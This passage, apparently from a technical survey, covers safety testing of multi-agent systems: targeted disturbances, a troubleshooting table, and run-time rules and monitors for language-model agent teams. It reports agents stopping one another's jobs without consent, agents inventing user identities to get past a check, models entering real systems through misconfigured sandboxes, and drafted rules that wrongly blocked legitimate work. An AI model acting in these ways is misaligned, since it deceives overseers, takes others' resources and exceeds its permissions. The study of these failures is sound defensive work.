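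| Training method | No disturbance | Random noise | Targeted disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 50.1 |

Testing with random noise alone would have made two of the four teams look safer than they were. The MAPPO-Lag team had a safety cost of zero under noise but 21.4 under the targeted disturbance. For the other two teams, noise did almost as much damage as the targeted disturbance.

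The targeted disturbances in the table didn't lower any team's task reward, so an operator who watched only performance wouldn't have noticed them. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the predicted safety cost with the observed one during operation. They also prove an upper limit on the extra safety cost from a disturbance lasting one step. The limit grows in proportion to the size of the disturbance but with the square of the number of agents affected, so protecting a few more agents' sensors may help more than reducing the noise in all of them.

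These tests assume an attacker who knows the agents' policies and the full state. They measure how badly a team can fail, but not how often it would fail by accident.

### From symptoms to causes

When a test fails, the visible problem may have several possible causes. The table gives a first check for each of the common ones.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The plan reverses when the agent replans | The budget applies only from the start, or the search stopped too early | Apply the budget at every belief; search again with ten times the simulations |
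| The shield has no action left | The agent started outside the winning region, or received an observation that the model rules out | Find the last step with an allowed action and compare the next observation with the model |
| The belief is near certainty just before a collision | Sensor errors share a cause, or the particle filter has lost the hazard | Replay the log with more particles and with a sensor that can get stuck |
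| Safety fails when one agent is added | The local rules assume a fixed team size, or agents can't see enough of one another | Recompute the rules for the larger team and widen each agent's view |
| The agent stays safe but never reaches its goal | The filter blocks every useful route, or the agent never gathers information | Record which condition blocks each action; test with the exact state |
| The planner reports no risk, but full runs fail | Too few simulations, or a wrong rule for combining risks | Compare predicted and actual failure rates |
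| Agents collide only when messages are late or lost | They disagree about what they all know | Delay and drop each type of message on purpose |
| Reward is normal, but safety cost rises | Altered or faulty observations | Monitor cost separately for each agent |

Replaying a failed run with the exact state is often the quickest way to narrow down the cause. If the failure disappears, the designer should check the sensors and the belief first. If it remains, the cause is more likely to be the planner, the shield or the requirement.

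### Teams of language-model agents

Language-model agents act through *tool calls*, requests for a program to do something such as cancel a booking or edit a file. No one has a trustworthy transition model for a team of such agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that very little is known about how agents behave together in complex, real-world settings.

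Without a transition model, a designer can't compute a winning region or use a model checker to bound the team's failure probability. Repeated trials are still useful, and the rule of 3,000 runs applies if the trials are independent and represent real use. But the result covers only the tested combination of models, instructions, tools and team size.

Team size can change behaviour considerably. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each of several simulated researchers an agent and made the agents share a computing budget. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. The larger teams had different tasks, so size may not explain the whole drop. Some other models' agents stopped or shrank one another's jobs without consent four to seven times per run. Paliskara and colleagues also found that, when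 agents placed group orders, blocking an order until the agent had read its messages rescued more failed orders than retrying did.

Researchers can also study recorded failures. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Stoica, 2025) sorts them into 14 types, which fall under poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results.

Some limits hold whatever the agents decide. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed the actions afterwards. A sandbox doesn't need a model of the agents to work, but it must be configured correctly. Sandboxes were misconfigured in the security tests where Claude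 models entered real systems.

### What run-time rules have achieved

A rule that checks each tool call before it runs is the closest equivalent to a shield. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns a company's written policy into such rules. A language model drafts the rules, but an ordinary program enforces them, using only facts from the user or from real tool results. In simulated customer service with a single agent, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for an airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for a shop.

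The drafted rules needed checking too. One required the agent to identify the user before taking any action, which blocked the two tools it needed to do so. A shield that blocks every action has the same problem. Automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the drafted airline rules and 13% of the drafted shop rules for such structural faults. Yu and colleagues also replayed the finished rules on old conversations to find any that would block legitimate work.

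Blocking a bad action doesn't ensure that the agent finds a good one. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a checker that caught up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely in most settings. They often invented user identities to get past the identity check. The models were small, and the checker let the last proposal through after three failed attempts, so the result may not carry over to stronger systems. By contrast, *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that fixed rules can raise task success by stopping mistakes the agent couldn't have undone.

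Rules can also cause many false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which general-purpose monitors flagged 70.1% of successful attacks in one benchmark but also 29.3% of harmless runs. If one run in a hundred were an attack, only about 2% of the alarms would be real. Even an accurate monitor usually covers only the next step or a short period, according to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), so a series of permitted actions can still end in harm.

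In a team, a rule that uses only one agent's information can miss violations. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, give the example of a marketing agent that announces a bug fix in a project called Titan. Only the research department's agent can see that the project is secret. The marketing agent would see the same message if the project were public, so a check that uses only its information can't distinguish the two cases. In simulated companies where each agent knew only its own department's rules, eight models broke the overall policy in 14% to 98% of risky cases.

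Wu and Gong's remedy labels each piece of information with its source. Before an agent sends the information on, a program checks with the source department's system whether this is allowed and receives only a yes or no. The label stays attached even if an agent rewrites the text. The system caught 96% of 160 violations, compared with 74% for a language model that judged each action by itself. But the published precision and accuracy imply that it also blocked 11 of 40 legitimate actions, while the language model blocked none. Wu and Gong prove that their system catches every violation if each rule exists in some department's database and every label reaches the program that needs it. The proof doesn't cover rules that people know but have never written down.
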